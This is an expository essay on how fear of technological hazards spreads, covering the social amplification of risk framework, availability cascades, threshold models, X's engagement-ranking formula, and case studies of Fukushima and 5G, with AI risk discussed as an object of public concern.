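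Their alternative follows a hazard through a sequence of steps, beginning with a risk event such as an accident, the discovery of a leak, or a report that people have been exposed to a poison. People learn about the event through pieces of information called signals. A single message can contain a fact (a factory emits so many milligrams of a pollutant each day), an inference (this threatens health), and an evaluation (this is more than the rules allow). It can also contain a symbol, such as the phrase "big business", which brings associations that aren't in the evidence. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to change a message's effect.

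Amplification stations receive the signals, change them and pass them on. Journalists, activists, government agencies, groups of friends and individuals who repeat the story all act as stations. People filter out most of what reaches them, interpret the rest with mental shortcuts, attach values to it and compare their interpretation with those of the people around them. Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it. A station can therefore alter a message twice, when interpreting it and when rewording it for the next audience.

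Scientists are also amplification stations. In 1984 the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, when Americans were very worried about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. From the start, politicians and reporters heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not about those from air. Public fear had influenced the expert assessment before any journalist could distort it.

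The public's response then has its own consequences, called ripple effects. They include lost sales, falling house prices, lawsuits, protests and new regulation, and they can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. French makers of a rival version were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

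Finally, the ripple effects create feedback, because people react to them as well as to the event. A lawsuit or a hearing can set off the whole sequence again. The response can also reduce or increase the physical danger. New rules may make a plant safer. But after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

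### Properties of an alarming message

Most people never experience a reactor accident or a poisoned well, so they depend on what others tell them. Kasperson and colleagues proposed that four properties of this information tend to amplify a risk: volume, dispute, dramatisation and symbolism.

The volume of media coverage affects how people see a risk, whether or not the information is accurate. Repeated stories draw attention to one hazard and away from others, and they remind people of earlier accidents. Balanced coverage may not reduce fear, because reassuring statements don't seem to cancel out frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (2018) summarises research on GM food by Frewer, Miles and Marsh that supports part of this. When the media reported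 worrying but unpublished findings, people saw more risk and less benefit in the technology. The fear seemed to fade as coverage declined, but people continued to see less benefit for at least a year.

When experts disagree, the public becomes less sure of the facts and less willing to believe official spokespeople, and people who already fear the hazard are likely to become more worried. Dramatisation makes an event easy to remember and picture. During the Three Mile Island accident, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days, and headlines after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster included "Thousands Dead!" Symbolism works through associations. Few people would want to live beside a "dump", although "disposal facility" can refer to the same place.

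Audiences also ask what an event reveals about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting concern, because everyone understands trains and knows they occasionally crash. A minor accident in a genetics laboratory may cause much more, because people take it as evidence that nobody has the technology under control. Kasperson and colleagues call this signal value. Their examples include a regulator or company official who resigns "in conscience", which leads the public to conclude that the managers are hiding the risks. The resignation alone can't show whether that conclusion is right.

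These were hypotheses in 1988, when newspapers and television were the main media. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (2021) cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that social media do not amplify every risk just by increasing the volume of messages, because a message can spread further without amplifying the risk to the same degree.

### Hidden hazards

The framework was also meant to explain why people neglect some risks. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of attenuation were radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are potent carcinogens sometimes found in peanut butter. They did not consider attenuation a defect in itself, because people would find it hard to cope with daily life if they worried about every risk in proportion to its size.

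In their 1991 essay "Hidden Hazards", Roger and Jeanne Kasperson described five kinds of hazard that tend to escape attention. Global elusive hazards, such as climate change, have causes and effects so far apart that it is hard to blame anyone. Ideological hazards are tied to something a society values, so people play down the harm and stress the benefits. Marginal hazards fall on people with little influence, such as farm workers who handle pesticides. Amplification-driven hazards do most of their damage through ripple effects, which standard risk assessments leave out. Value-threatening hazards slowly alter institutions and ways of life, and technology changes faster than institutions can respond. At least the global elusive, ideological and value-threatening categories could apply to AI.

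A list like this is easy to misuse. Someone campaigning against a trivial hazard can always say that the public ignores it because it is elusive or offends a powerful ideology. The explanation is useful only when there is independent evidence that the hazard is serious. Such evidence exists for radon, since the EPA can estimate the yearly deaths it causes from studies of exposed people. Kasperson and Kasperson (1996), in *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, treated amplification and attenuation as a pair and argued that how institutions handle a risk does much to determine its effects.

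### The 128 hazard events

To test the framework, its creators assembled data on 128 hazard events, most from the previous ten years. *Social amplification of risk*, an early report on the data, compared the roles of physical consequences, media coverage and public perception in producing social and economic impacts. It concluded that amplification substantially affected the kind and size of the impacts. Amplification also varied systematically with features of the hazards and events, which counts against the idea that the public panics at random.

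Ortwin Renn and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1992. They measured five groups of variables: physical consequences, press coverage, lay people's perceptions, public responses such as political mobilisation, and the final economic and political impact. The number of people exposed to a hazard affected what followed at least as much as the harm it had done. Perceptions and mobilisation also appeared to add considerably to the impact, alongside press coverage.

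The finding about exposure makes the public look more sensible than the word "amplification" implies. If a leak reaches 50,000 people and injures two, the other 49,998 have good reason to ask what happened and whether it will happen again. The number of people exposed gives some indication of how bad an event could have been, which a casualty count does not measure.

The study is weaker on cause and effect. Newspapers cover events that are already having political or economic consequences, so the correlation between coverage and impact may exist partly because impact leads to coverage. An event also had to attract some notice to get into the data, so the most attenuated hazards are probably missing. In the 1980s a few editors decided what most people would hear about, so the strength of the relationships may not carry over to platforms where anyone can post.

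### Availability cascades

The 1988 framework describes how a warning spreads but explains less about why people pass it on. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a more exact account in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They built their theory on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, about 500,000 road collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996. Hardly any Americans fear deer, partly because the media seldom mention these deaths.

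Two kinds of social influence can turn this habit into a cascade. In an informational cascade, people treat the beliefs of others as evidence. Suppose Ames appears to think a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but assumes Ames has a reason. Cotton would have dismissed the idea if only one person held it, but takes it seriously because two do. Douglas sees three worried people and asks no questions, and Entin decides that so many friends can't all be mistaken. All five now believe the dump is dangerous, based only on what Ames knew, and Ames may have had no evidence.

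None of the five has behaved stupidly, since few people have time to read toxicology and other people's opinions are often a reasonable substitute. The process happens only in a group whose members know little about the subject themselves and differ in how easily they are persuaded. If they were all equally easy to persuade, they would change their minds at once or not at all.

In a reputational cascade, people repeat a belief to win approval or avoid trouble, whatever they privately think. If sceptics are being accused of a cover-up, an official may endorse a report he knows to be doubtful. Each person who does this makes the belief look more popular and the next person less free to object. An opinion poll with named respondents would then exaggerate support for a policy, so Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous surveys.

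The two processes usually work together, and Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade. A cascade can stop at the edge of a social group, because people will ignore a claim from a source they distrust however often they hear it. One group may become certain that all pesticides are deadly while another becomes certain that global warming is a fraud. Competition between news outlets speeds cascades up, because even editors who would prefer to check a frightening story first risk losing readers to outlets that don't wait.

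### A hundred people and one warning

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much such a process can depend on one person. His example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) was a riot, but he applied the same reasoning to strikes, new technologies and rumours. It could also apply to a hypothetical group chat of 100 parents, each with a threshold for forwarding a warning about a new app. The threshold is the number of others who must forward the warning before that parent does. One parent has a threshold of 0 and will forward it unprompted, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99.

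The parent with threshold 0 forwards the warning, which prompts the parent with threshold 1 to forward it too. Those two forwards prompt the parent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined in. If a single parent's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first parent still forwards the warning, but nobody else does, because everyone else needs to see at least two forwards. This change raises the group's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

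The general rule is short. If n(t) is the number of people who have joined after t rounds, then

n(t + 1) = F(n(t)),

where F(x) is the number of people whose threshold is x or less. The process ends when F(n) = n. In the original group F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2 and F(2) is 3, so the total keeps rising until it reaches 100. In the altered group F(1) is 1, and it stops there.

Thresholds that follow a bell curve can behave in much the same way as a perfectly even row of them. If a group's average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread, is 12, the equation gives a final total of about 4 people in 100. If the standard deviation is 13, practically everyone joins. A survey that reported only the average would show no difference between the two groups. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention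 from the average level of interest to its distribution.

A warning's reach is therefore poor evidence of its truth. The warning to the parents and the facts about the app were the same in both versions, but the warning reached everybody in one and nobody new in the other. Reach can be evidence if people check a claim before repeating it, because a true claim should then meet lower thresholds and travel further. But very few people can check a claim about nuclear waste or about what a future AI system will do, so the reach of such claims depends mainly on who is in the group and who happened to speak first.

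In this highly simplified model, everyone can see everyone else, thresholds never change and nobody withdraws. Real people sometimes forward a message on impulse, which could keep it spreading across a one-person gap in the thresholds. Outcomes in large groups may therefore be steadier than in the example, though they could still change abruptly when the distribution of thresholds shifts.

### Availability entrepreneurs and proposed remedies

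Someone who wants a cascade can also deliberately fill a gap in the thresholds. Suppose an outsider joins the altered parents' group and posts the warning. One parent forwards it unprompted, which makes two posts, enough for the two parents who now have a threshold of 2. The total rises to four, then to six, and the cascade continues until everybody has forwarded the warning.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to do this availability entrepreneurs. At Love Canal, the residents' leader, Lois Gibbs, and her neighbours took a child's and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Companies do it too, publicising a few enormous damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits. Many availability entrepreneurs sincerely believe in the danger, partly because they spend their time with others who do. Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they use the same technique,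 since their paper opens with three vivid cases to convince readers that such cases mislead.

Such campaigns can be useful. A person who complained about second-hand smoke in the 1970s risked looking petty, and it took a campaign to make such complaints respectable. When people don't mention a real danger because those who raise it seem like fanatics, a campaign may be the only way to get a hearing, and campaigners may have to exaggerate to be noticed. Kuran and Sunstein accept that this sometimes benefits society, but a campaign against an imaginary danger would use the same methods.

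Kuran and Sunstein therefore proposed putting checks between a public outcry and a law. In Congress, a new committee would rank risks against each other and have some authority over spending as well as legislation. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind new regulations, and could do so anonymously because scientists also worry about their reputations. A website would list risks and their probabilities in language a high-school student could follow. The White House office that reviews regulations would gain powers to set priorities, and courts could strike down rules that plainly did more harm than good. Kuran and Sunstein also cautiously defended laws that let producers sue people who spread deliberate falsehoods about food, though they conceded that these laws might silence honest warnings.

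Cost-benefit analysis has the best example in its favour. Officials once considered requiring small children to fly in their own safety seats. An analysis found that the rule would increase deaths, because the extra cost would lead some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous. That finding helped to defeat the proposal. The website Kuran and Sunstein proposed looks less promising, because most of the information they wanted to publish is now easy to find online, and food and vaccine scares have continued.

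Most of these safeguards would slow the response to public alarm, although Kuran and Sunstein also want officials to look for large risks that the public is ignoring. The safeguards also depend on someone being able to estimate the risk. A committee can rank the risks from deer, asbestos and radon because it can count deaths or use reasonable models. Without either, it would have to rely on the judgment of whichever experts it invited.

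### Prediction

Some critics say that the social amplification framework is untestable and useful, at most, for explaining past events. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reports this criticism and the usual reply, which is that a framework can organise evidence and improve communication without predicting anything. The 1988 paper expressed hope for a theory that would explain why some events are amplified more than others, and said that time would tell whether it could forecast public reactions.

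The critics are largely right. *The Day After* had volume, drama and symbolism, and its subject was already in dispute, but it had little measurable effect on average opinion. A defender of the framework could say that other stations weakened the message, but could have credited the four properties if opinion had changed, so neither result would have counted against the framework. The theory of availability cascades has a similar weakness. Kuran and Sunstein say that the beliefs cascades produce may last indefinitely and also that a small shock may overturn them, and they concede that the small events that matter can't always be identified beforehand.

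Granovetter's model suggests that predictions fail partly because small differences between people can change how far a warning spreads. If one person in a hundred can decide whether a warning spreads, no theory based on the warning's content will predict its reach very well. That excuses some failed predictions, but it doesn't confirm explanations made after the event. The framework is best used as a checklist of questions to test against evidence, such as whether coverage rose before concern did.

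### The public as a faulty receiver

The theory's terms "signal" and "station" come from communications engineering, where a good receiver reproduces what the source sent. Applied to the public, they can suggest that experts send a correct message and everyone else distorts it. Bearth and Siegrist (2022) question this normative side of the theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*. They treat trust as an ordinary part of how people deal with each other, and reject the view that declining public trust is simply a deficit that experts should repair.

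Kasperson and colleagues anticipated some of this. They noted that communication is more complicated than the electronic metaphor implies, because people judge a message together with its source. Listeners who discount a press release from the nuclear industry are using relevant information about who wrote it. The 1988 paper even describes amplification as a way for society to correct narrow technical estimates, bringing them closer to the full harm of a hazard.

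This answers criticism of the theory better than criticism of its language. Most readers take "amplified" to mean "exaggerated", however the theory defines it. British shoppers who distrusted ministers about beef in 1996 were responding to a decade of unjustified reassurance. Dismissing their distrust as noise would overlook how accurate it was.

### Power and interests

A company may own the data, employ the scientists and pay for the advertising, but a diagram of stations relaying a message can make its role look similar to that of a newspaper or a worried parent. The main diagram in the 1988 paper traces the possible impacts of a risk event on a corporation, so the firm appears as the party harmed by amplification, though it could equally have arranged the attenuation.

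Later work has tried to fill the gap. *Integrating politics with the social amplification of risk framework* uses evidence from criminal justice, where some incidents lead to stricter rules and others are forgotten, often with little relation to the assessed risk. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, notes that researchers have also extended the framework to language, culture, emotion and politics. Kuran and Sunstein's concept of availability entrepreneurs, who have agendas and choose their tactics, also partly fills the gap.

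The framework has listed agencies, firms and activists as stations from the beginning, so defenders can fairly say that it doesn't exclude interests. But it doesn't explain which interests win. For lawmaking it matters which stations can reach a committee chair, draft a bill or finance a campaign, and the volume of public concern may be a minor influence by comparison. Anyone applying the framework has to find out from other sources which stations can do these things.

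### The missing baseline

Calling a risk "amplified" implies a baseline, and critics have asked from the start what that baseline is. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* distinguishes a risk that is getting more attention from one that has become greater, and warns against assuming that the media simply exaggerate. The 1988 paper's radical answer is that there is no "true" risk beneath a "distorted" one, because social responses help determine how large the risk is. On that view, a shutdown that ruins a town is part of the harm from a reactor accident even if no radiation escaped.

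This reply is hard to apply consistently. Without a baseline, nobody could say that the risk from radon is attenuated, and the framework would lose attenuation, which is half its subject. In practice, the framework's supporters still use expert estimates. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still described the problem as events that experts assess as relatively minor but that cause strong public concern. Supporters have also varied in what they say is amplified. In 1988 it was the signals and the whole social response, whereas the summary of the 2003 essay collection by Kasperson and colleagues refers to social and individual factors that "amplify or dampen" perceptions of risk.

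A more modest reply is that, for many hazards, "amplified" can mean "large relative to the best available estimate", provided that the estimate is decent and everyone remembers that it may be wrong. The rival estimates for Alar, for instance, differed less than sixfold, so a parent could have relied on either.

Catastrophic AI risk has no best available estimate of that kind. Researchers have no accident record or animal test to extrapolate from, and they disagree about how the harm would occur. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Well-known people in the field have put the chance of an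 AI catastrophe anywhere from below 1% to above 90%.

Suppose a video doubles the number of people who fear extinction. Someone who accepts the lowest of these figures will probably see amplification, while someone who accepts the highest will see a small correction to years of attenuation. Both can be applying the framework correctly. Comparing the reaction with the harm done so far doesn't settle the disagreement, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so any reaction would count as amplified.

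Experts are part of this process too. They read the same posts as everyone else and want their colleagues' approval. A researcher in a safety organisation may hear high risk estimates every day, and one at a company with a product to sell may hear low ones, so each group could have its own informational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein recognised that scientists can join a cascade instead of stopping it. Averaging the experts' estimates would not remove that bias, and even agreeing on which experts to include would be hard.

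Some questions about the spread of AI fear can be answered without estimating the risk. A researcher can compare a popular clip with the experiment it describes to see whether the clip leaves out a condition or exaggerates a result. Repeated polls can show whether concern rose in a month when a video spread widely but no new evidence appeared. Attention to present AI harms can be compared more directly with how often they occur, because police reports, court cases and victim surveys give at least a rough count of sexual deepfakes or frauds.

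## How ranking by engagement changed the spread of fear, 2012–2026

Software now makes many of the choices that editors made in the 1980s about what people see. In 2012 YouTube began favouring videos that people would watch for longer, and in 2016 Twitter, now called X, introduced a feed that ranked posts instead of showing the newest first. Ranking by engagement spreads frightening posts only if people reply to, share or watch them more than other posts, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

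### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X is the clearest example because it has published more of its code than its rivals. When a user opens the main feed, the software collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a worldwide pool, as X explained in the notes to its May 2026 release. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

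score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight for that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

Twitter first published the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called them the most important part of the release because no major platform had disclosed such a formula before. A later release left the weights out (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). A Cornell computer scientist described that code as "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like",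 2026).

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The model makes about sixty predictions of how likely such actions are, and the weights multiply these probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some users concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to affect the score at all.

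Suppose X could show a user either of two posts about the same laboratory test of an AI model. One, a clip, claims that the AI "tried to escape", and the other explains what the researchers had told the model to do. In a survey, viewers rate the clip 4 out of 10 for usefulness and the explanation 8. The probabilities below are invented, and all other predictions are the same for both posts.

| Action | Weight | Clip: probability | Clip: points | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points |
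|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.173 | | 0.120 |

The clip ranks higher than the explanation, although viewers are half as likely to like it and find it half as useful. Much of its lead comes from replies, which count the same whether the writer is terrified, amused or correcting a mistake. If the clip came from a stranger and the explanation from an account the user follows, X would multiply the clip's score by 0.75, reducing it to 0.130, but the clip would still rank higher.

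Small changes could reverse the order. If the model predicted five reports per 10,000 viewers instead of two, the clip's score would drop to 0.103. X also adds 0.004 for each second it predicts the user will spend on a post, so the explanation would come first if its predicted time were 14 seconds longer than the clip's.

On feeds ranked partly by viewing time, people can also help a frightening clip spread just by watching it. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long people would watch each video and whether they would like or comment on it. Narayanan warned in 2023 that ranking by passive signals, such as pausing on a post, favours content that people can't help staring at but would never share.

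It's impossible to tell from the weights alone whether frightening posts get higher predictions, because the model learns its predictions from how users respond to posts.

### Warnings passed from person to person

People can make a message more alarming without software. In Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier's *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), volunteers formed 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was disputed, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

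Most of the facts were lost as people passed them on. In one chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and three the last, all of them distorted. Negative statements declined less than positive ones. According to curves fitted to the data, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones.

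Listeners' opinions followed the slant of what they heard. The researchers modelled this with a simple rule:

new concern = old concern + s × (slant − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1, and slant is the share of a message's positive and negative statements that are negative. Listeners in the experiment moved about 45% of the way from their own level of concern to the message's slant (s ≈ 0.45). Someone with a concern of 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative therefore moves to about 0.58, and is then likely to leave out some of the reassuring points when talking to the next listener.

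In simulations, this loop pushed like-minded groups towards what they already believed. Worried groups turned a neutral message into a warning, while relaxed groups turned it into reassurance. The volunteers were already fairly wary of chemicals, averaging about 0.65 on the scale, which may explain part of the drift towards alarm. The same process could lead an initially unconcerned group to play down a real danger.

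Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread affects how negatively people talk about a hazard. They had 154 people write messages to each other in 14 chains. Half the chains were about nuclear energy, the more dreaded hazard, and half were about food additives. Each chain began with articles containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Of the statements people passed on, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the additive chains. Messages about nuclear energy grew more negative along the chain, while those about additives showed no clear trend. But the two trends did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence that people talk more negatively about dreaded hazards than that such talk grows more negative faster.

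Jagiello and Hills also split each chain at the sixth person and gave one branch the original balanced articles again. The messages in that branch became more accurate, but not clearly less negative. There were seven chains about nuclear power, too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit. People who already knew more about the subject passed on less negativity, which suggests that informing people before a scare may work better than correcting them afterwards.

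A follow-up experiment, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found that people under stress amplified a risk less, so anxious people do not always spread more alarm.

### Clicks and shares

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, specialised in stories that spread on social media. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to random groups of visitors and compared the results. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering more than 205 million headline views and about 2.8 million clicks. Because the competing headlines led to the same story, differences in clicks came from the wording.

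Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word brought roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 people who saw the headline. A platform that tests thousands of headlines on millions of people can exploit even this tiny effect on each reader.

Upworthy headlines with more words related to fear got slightly fewer clicks, those with more sad words got slightly more, and anger made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted that fear and anger would both attract readers. They suggest that people share a warning partly to show others what they care about or which group they belong to, a motive that doesn't apply to clicking because it is private. Upworthy also advertised itself as a source of positive news, so its visitors may have been unusually keen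 to avoid frightening stories.

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* suggests that people generally share bad news more than other news. Most such comparisons are weaker evidence than Upworthy's experiments, because the stories differ in more than their wording. Still, a ranking formula that weights replies and copied links far more heavily than likes could spread a warning that relatively few people would have chosen to read.

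### The Twitter audit

Testing the effect of ranking requires comparing a ranked feed with what people would have seen without ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

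The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23. (The standard deviation measures how much those chronological tweets varied.) Readers reported feeling more anxious after the ranked tweets, by 0.12 standard deviations, and happier by the same amount. Ranking therefore favoured several emotions, anger most of all. A post about AI that blames someone may rank higher under such a system than one that is only frightening.

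Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is the best real evidence that what a formula rewards can differ from what people say they value, as in the invented example. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and anxiety fell. But much of the improvement in political tone came from removing tweets by the other side, so this method might make it harder for a warning to reach people in the other party.

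The volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show whether people's views changed over the following months.

### Experiments on belief

Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test the lasting effects of feed ranking on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They gave a random group chronological feeds for three months. Those people spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not detectably change. Critics later noted that Meta had temporary measures against misinformation in place during part of the experiment, so the ranked feed may have been milder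 than usual.

An experiment on X suggests another reason why switching off the ranking had no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the ranking on as well as off.

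Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the ranking on moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime, immigration and inflation. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

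Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed in either group. In a more targeted experiment during the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move aggressively partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. This did shift feelings towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

There is less evidence on video. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website they had built to resemble YouTube. Slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions about policy. But a few sessions on such a site can't reproduce months of scrolling through TikTok, so the effect of short-video feeds on belief is still largely unknown.

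These findings are compatible. Changing the ranking alters a feed immediately, while most people's political opinions rest on years of experience and on sources outside the feed. Switching the ranking off for one person also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged, so writers and video makers still have the same reasons to produce whatever ranks well. An experiment that changes individual people's feeds therefore can't measure what would happen if that incentive disappeared for everyone.

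The change in priorities on X is probably the most relevant result for lawmaking, because it resembles a change in salience. Feed ranking could affect how much priority people give a hazard even if it doesn't persuade them that the hazard is real. None of these experiments measured fear of AI or any other technology. Opinions on AI may be easier to change than party loyalties because they are newer, but this is a guess.

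### Ranking, users and newsrooms

A frightening post can reach a large audience without ranking, because users follow alarming accounts and forward their posts, and news outlets report on posts that are already popular. A large audience alone is therefore not evidence that ranking spread the fear. In the chain experiments, messages became more negative without any ranking. YouTube research that Milli and colleagues cite found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had blamed the recommendations.

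The clearest effect of ranking was to give already popular posts more viewers. The average post in the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feeds. Ranking also changed whose posts people saw. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11% in the ranked ones, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. Someone who learns about a hazard from a ranked feed is therefore less likely to hear about it from a news organisation.

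Users' choices are hard to separate completely from the effects of ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that ranking has shown them. After seven weeks with ranking switched on, users' *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on. Studies that treat the chronological feed as a record of free choice therefore leave out part of ranking's influence.

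News can also start the spread of fear on social media. When doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States in 2014, tweets about the disease rose from 100 a minute to 6,000, according to reporting cited by Jagiello and Hills, and false claims soon appeared that it spread through air, water and food. Twitter did not yet rank its feed. Fear can also spread from social media to the news. A journalist who covers a viral post brings it to people who don't use the platform, including many legislators. Requiring chronological feeds would not affect either route.

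### Fukushima and the German nuclear exit

Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power was the most drastic change in the law to follow a technological scare in the social media era, and it owed little to engagement ranking. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people in Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, while the evacuation contributed to the deaths of some 2,000 people, many of them elderly. At the time, Twitter still showed posts in chronological order, Facebook was much less popular in Germany than it later became, and most Germans followed the disaster on television.

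Months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident, it ordered the seven oldest to shut down. On 27 March the Greens won about 24% of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, and went on to lead the state's government. On 30 June the national parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every remaining reactor by the end of 2022.

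Fear after the Fukushima accident put nuclear power at the top of the agenda, but Germany also had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, a party founded partly on that cause, and an exit plan, passed by an earlier government in 2002, that Merkel's coalition could return to. British viewers saw the same pictures of exploding reactor buildings, but their government later approved a new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point.

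The German law fitted the risk poorly. The government's reactor safety commission found that German plants had better protection against flooding and power failure than Fukushima. Coal replaced part of the lost electricity, and in 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it also removed a small chance of a very large accident and helped build political support for renewable energy. The law stayed in force, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023 after a short delay during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

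### The 5G scare

Fear of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, spread much more through ranked platforms. Some campaigners had opposed the technology on health grounds for years, and in early 2020 a rumour spread that it caused or worsened Covid-19. In one week that April, about half of British adults who used the internet told Ofcom, the communications regulator, that they had come across such claims. Arsonists attacked dozens of phone masts, some of which did not carry 5G.

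The rumour also spread outside the platforms. Celebrities passed it on, and the presenter Eamonn Holmes suggested on national television that journalists should not dismiss it so quickly. Many people spread it while arguing against it. Wasim Ahmed and colleagues examined 233 tweets from the period and found that about a third supported the supposed link and about a third denounced or mocked it. Under a ranking formula that rewards replies, the mockery could also have helped the rumour reach new people.

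Governments mostly acted against the rumour and did not restrict the technology. Ministers pressed the platforms to remove the claims, and Ofcom reprimanded broadcasters. In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, but for security reasons. A few local authorities in Switzerland and elsewhere delayed new masts on health grounds, but this did little to slow the spread of the networks.

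The comparison with Fukushima can't isolate the effect of ranking, because one scare began with three real meltdowns and the other with a false claim. The 5G scare also lacked the conditions that had made Germany's nuclear exit easy to pass. No major party had campaigned against 5G, no government had an unused ban ready, and the main expert bodies agreed that emissions within the existing limits were safe. In the United States, frightened residents also faced federal preemption. A 1996 law bars local governments from refusing a mast because of its radio emissions if it meets federal limits, so a town council could object to how a 5G mast looked but not to its radiation.

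## Expert warnings about AI and the first legislative responses, 2014–2024

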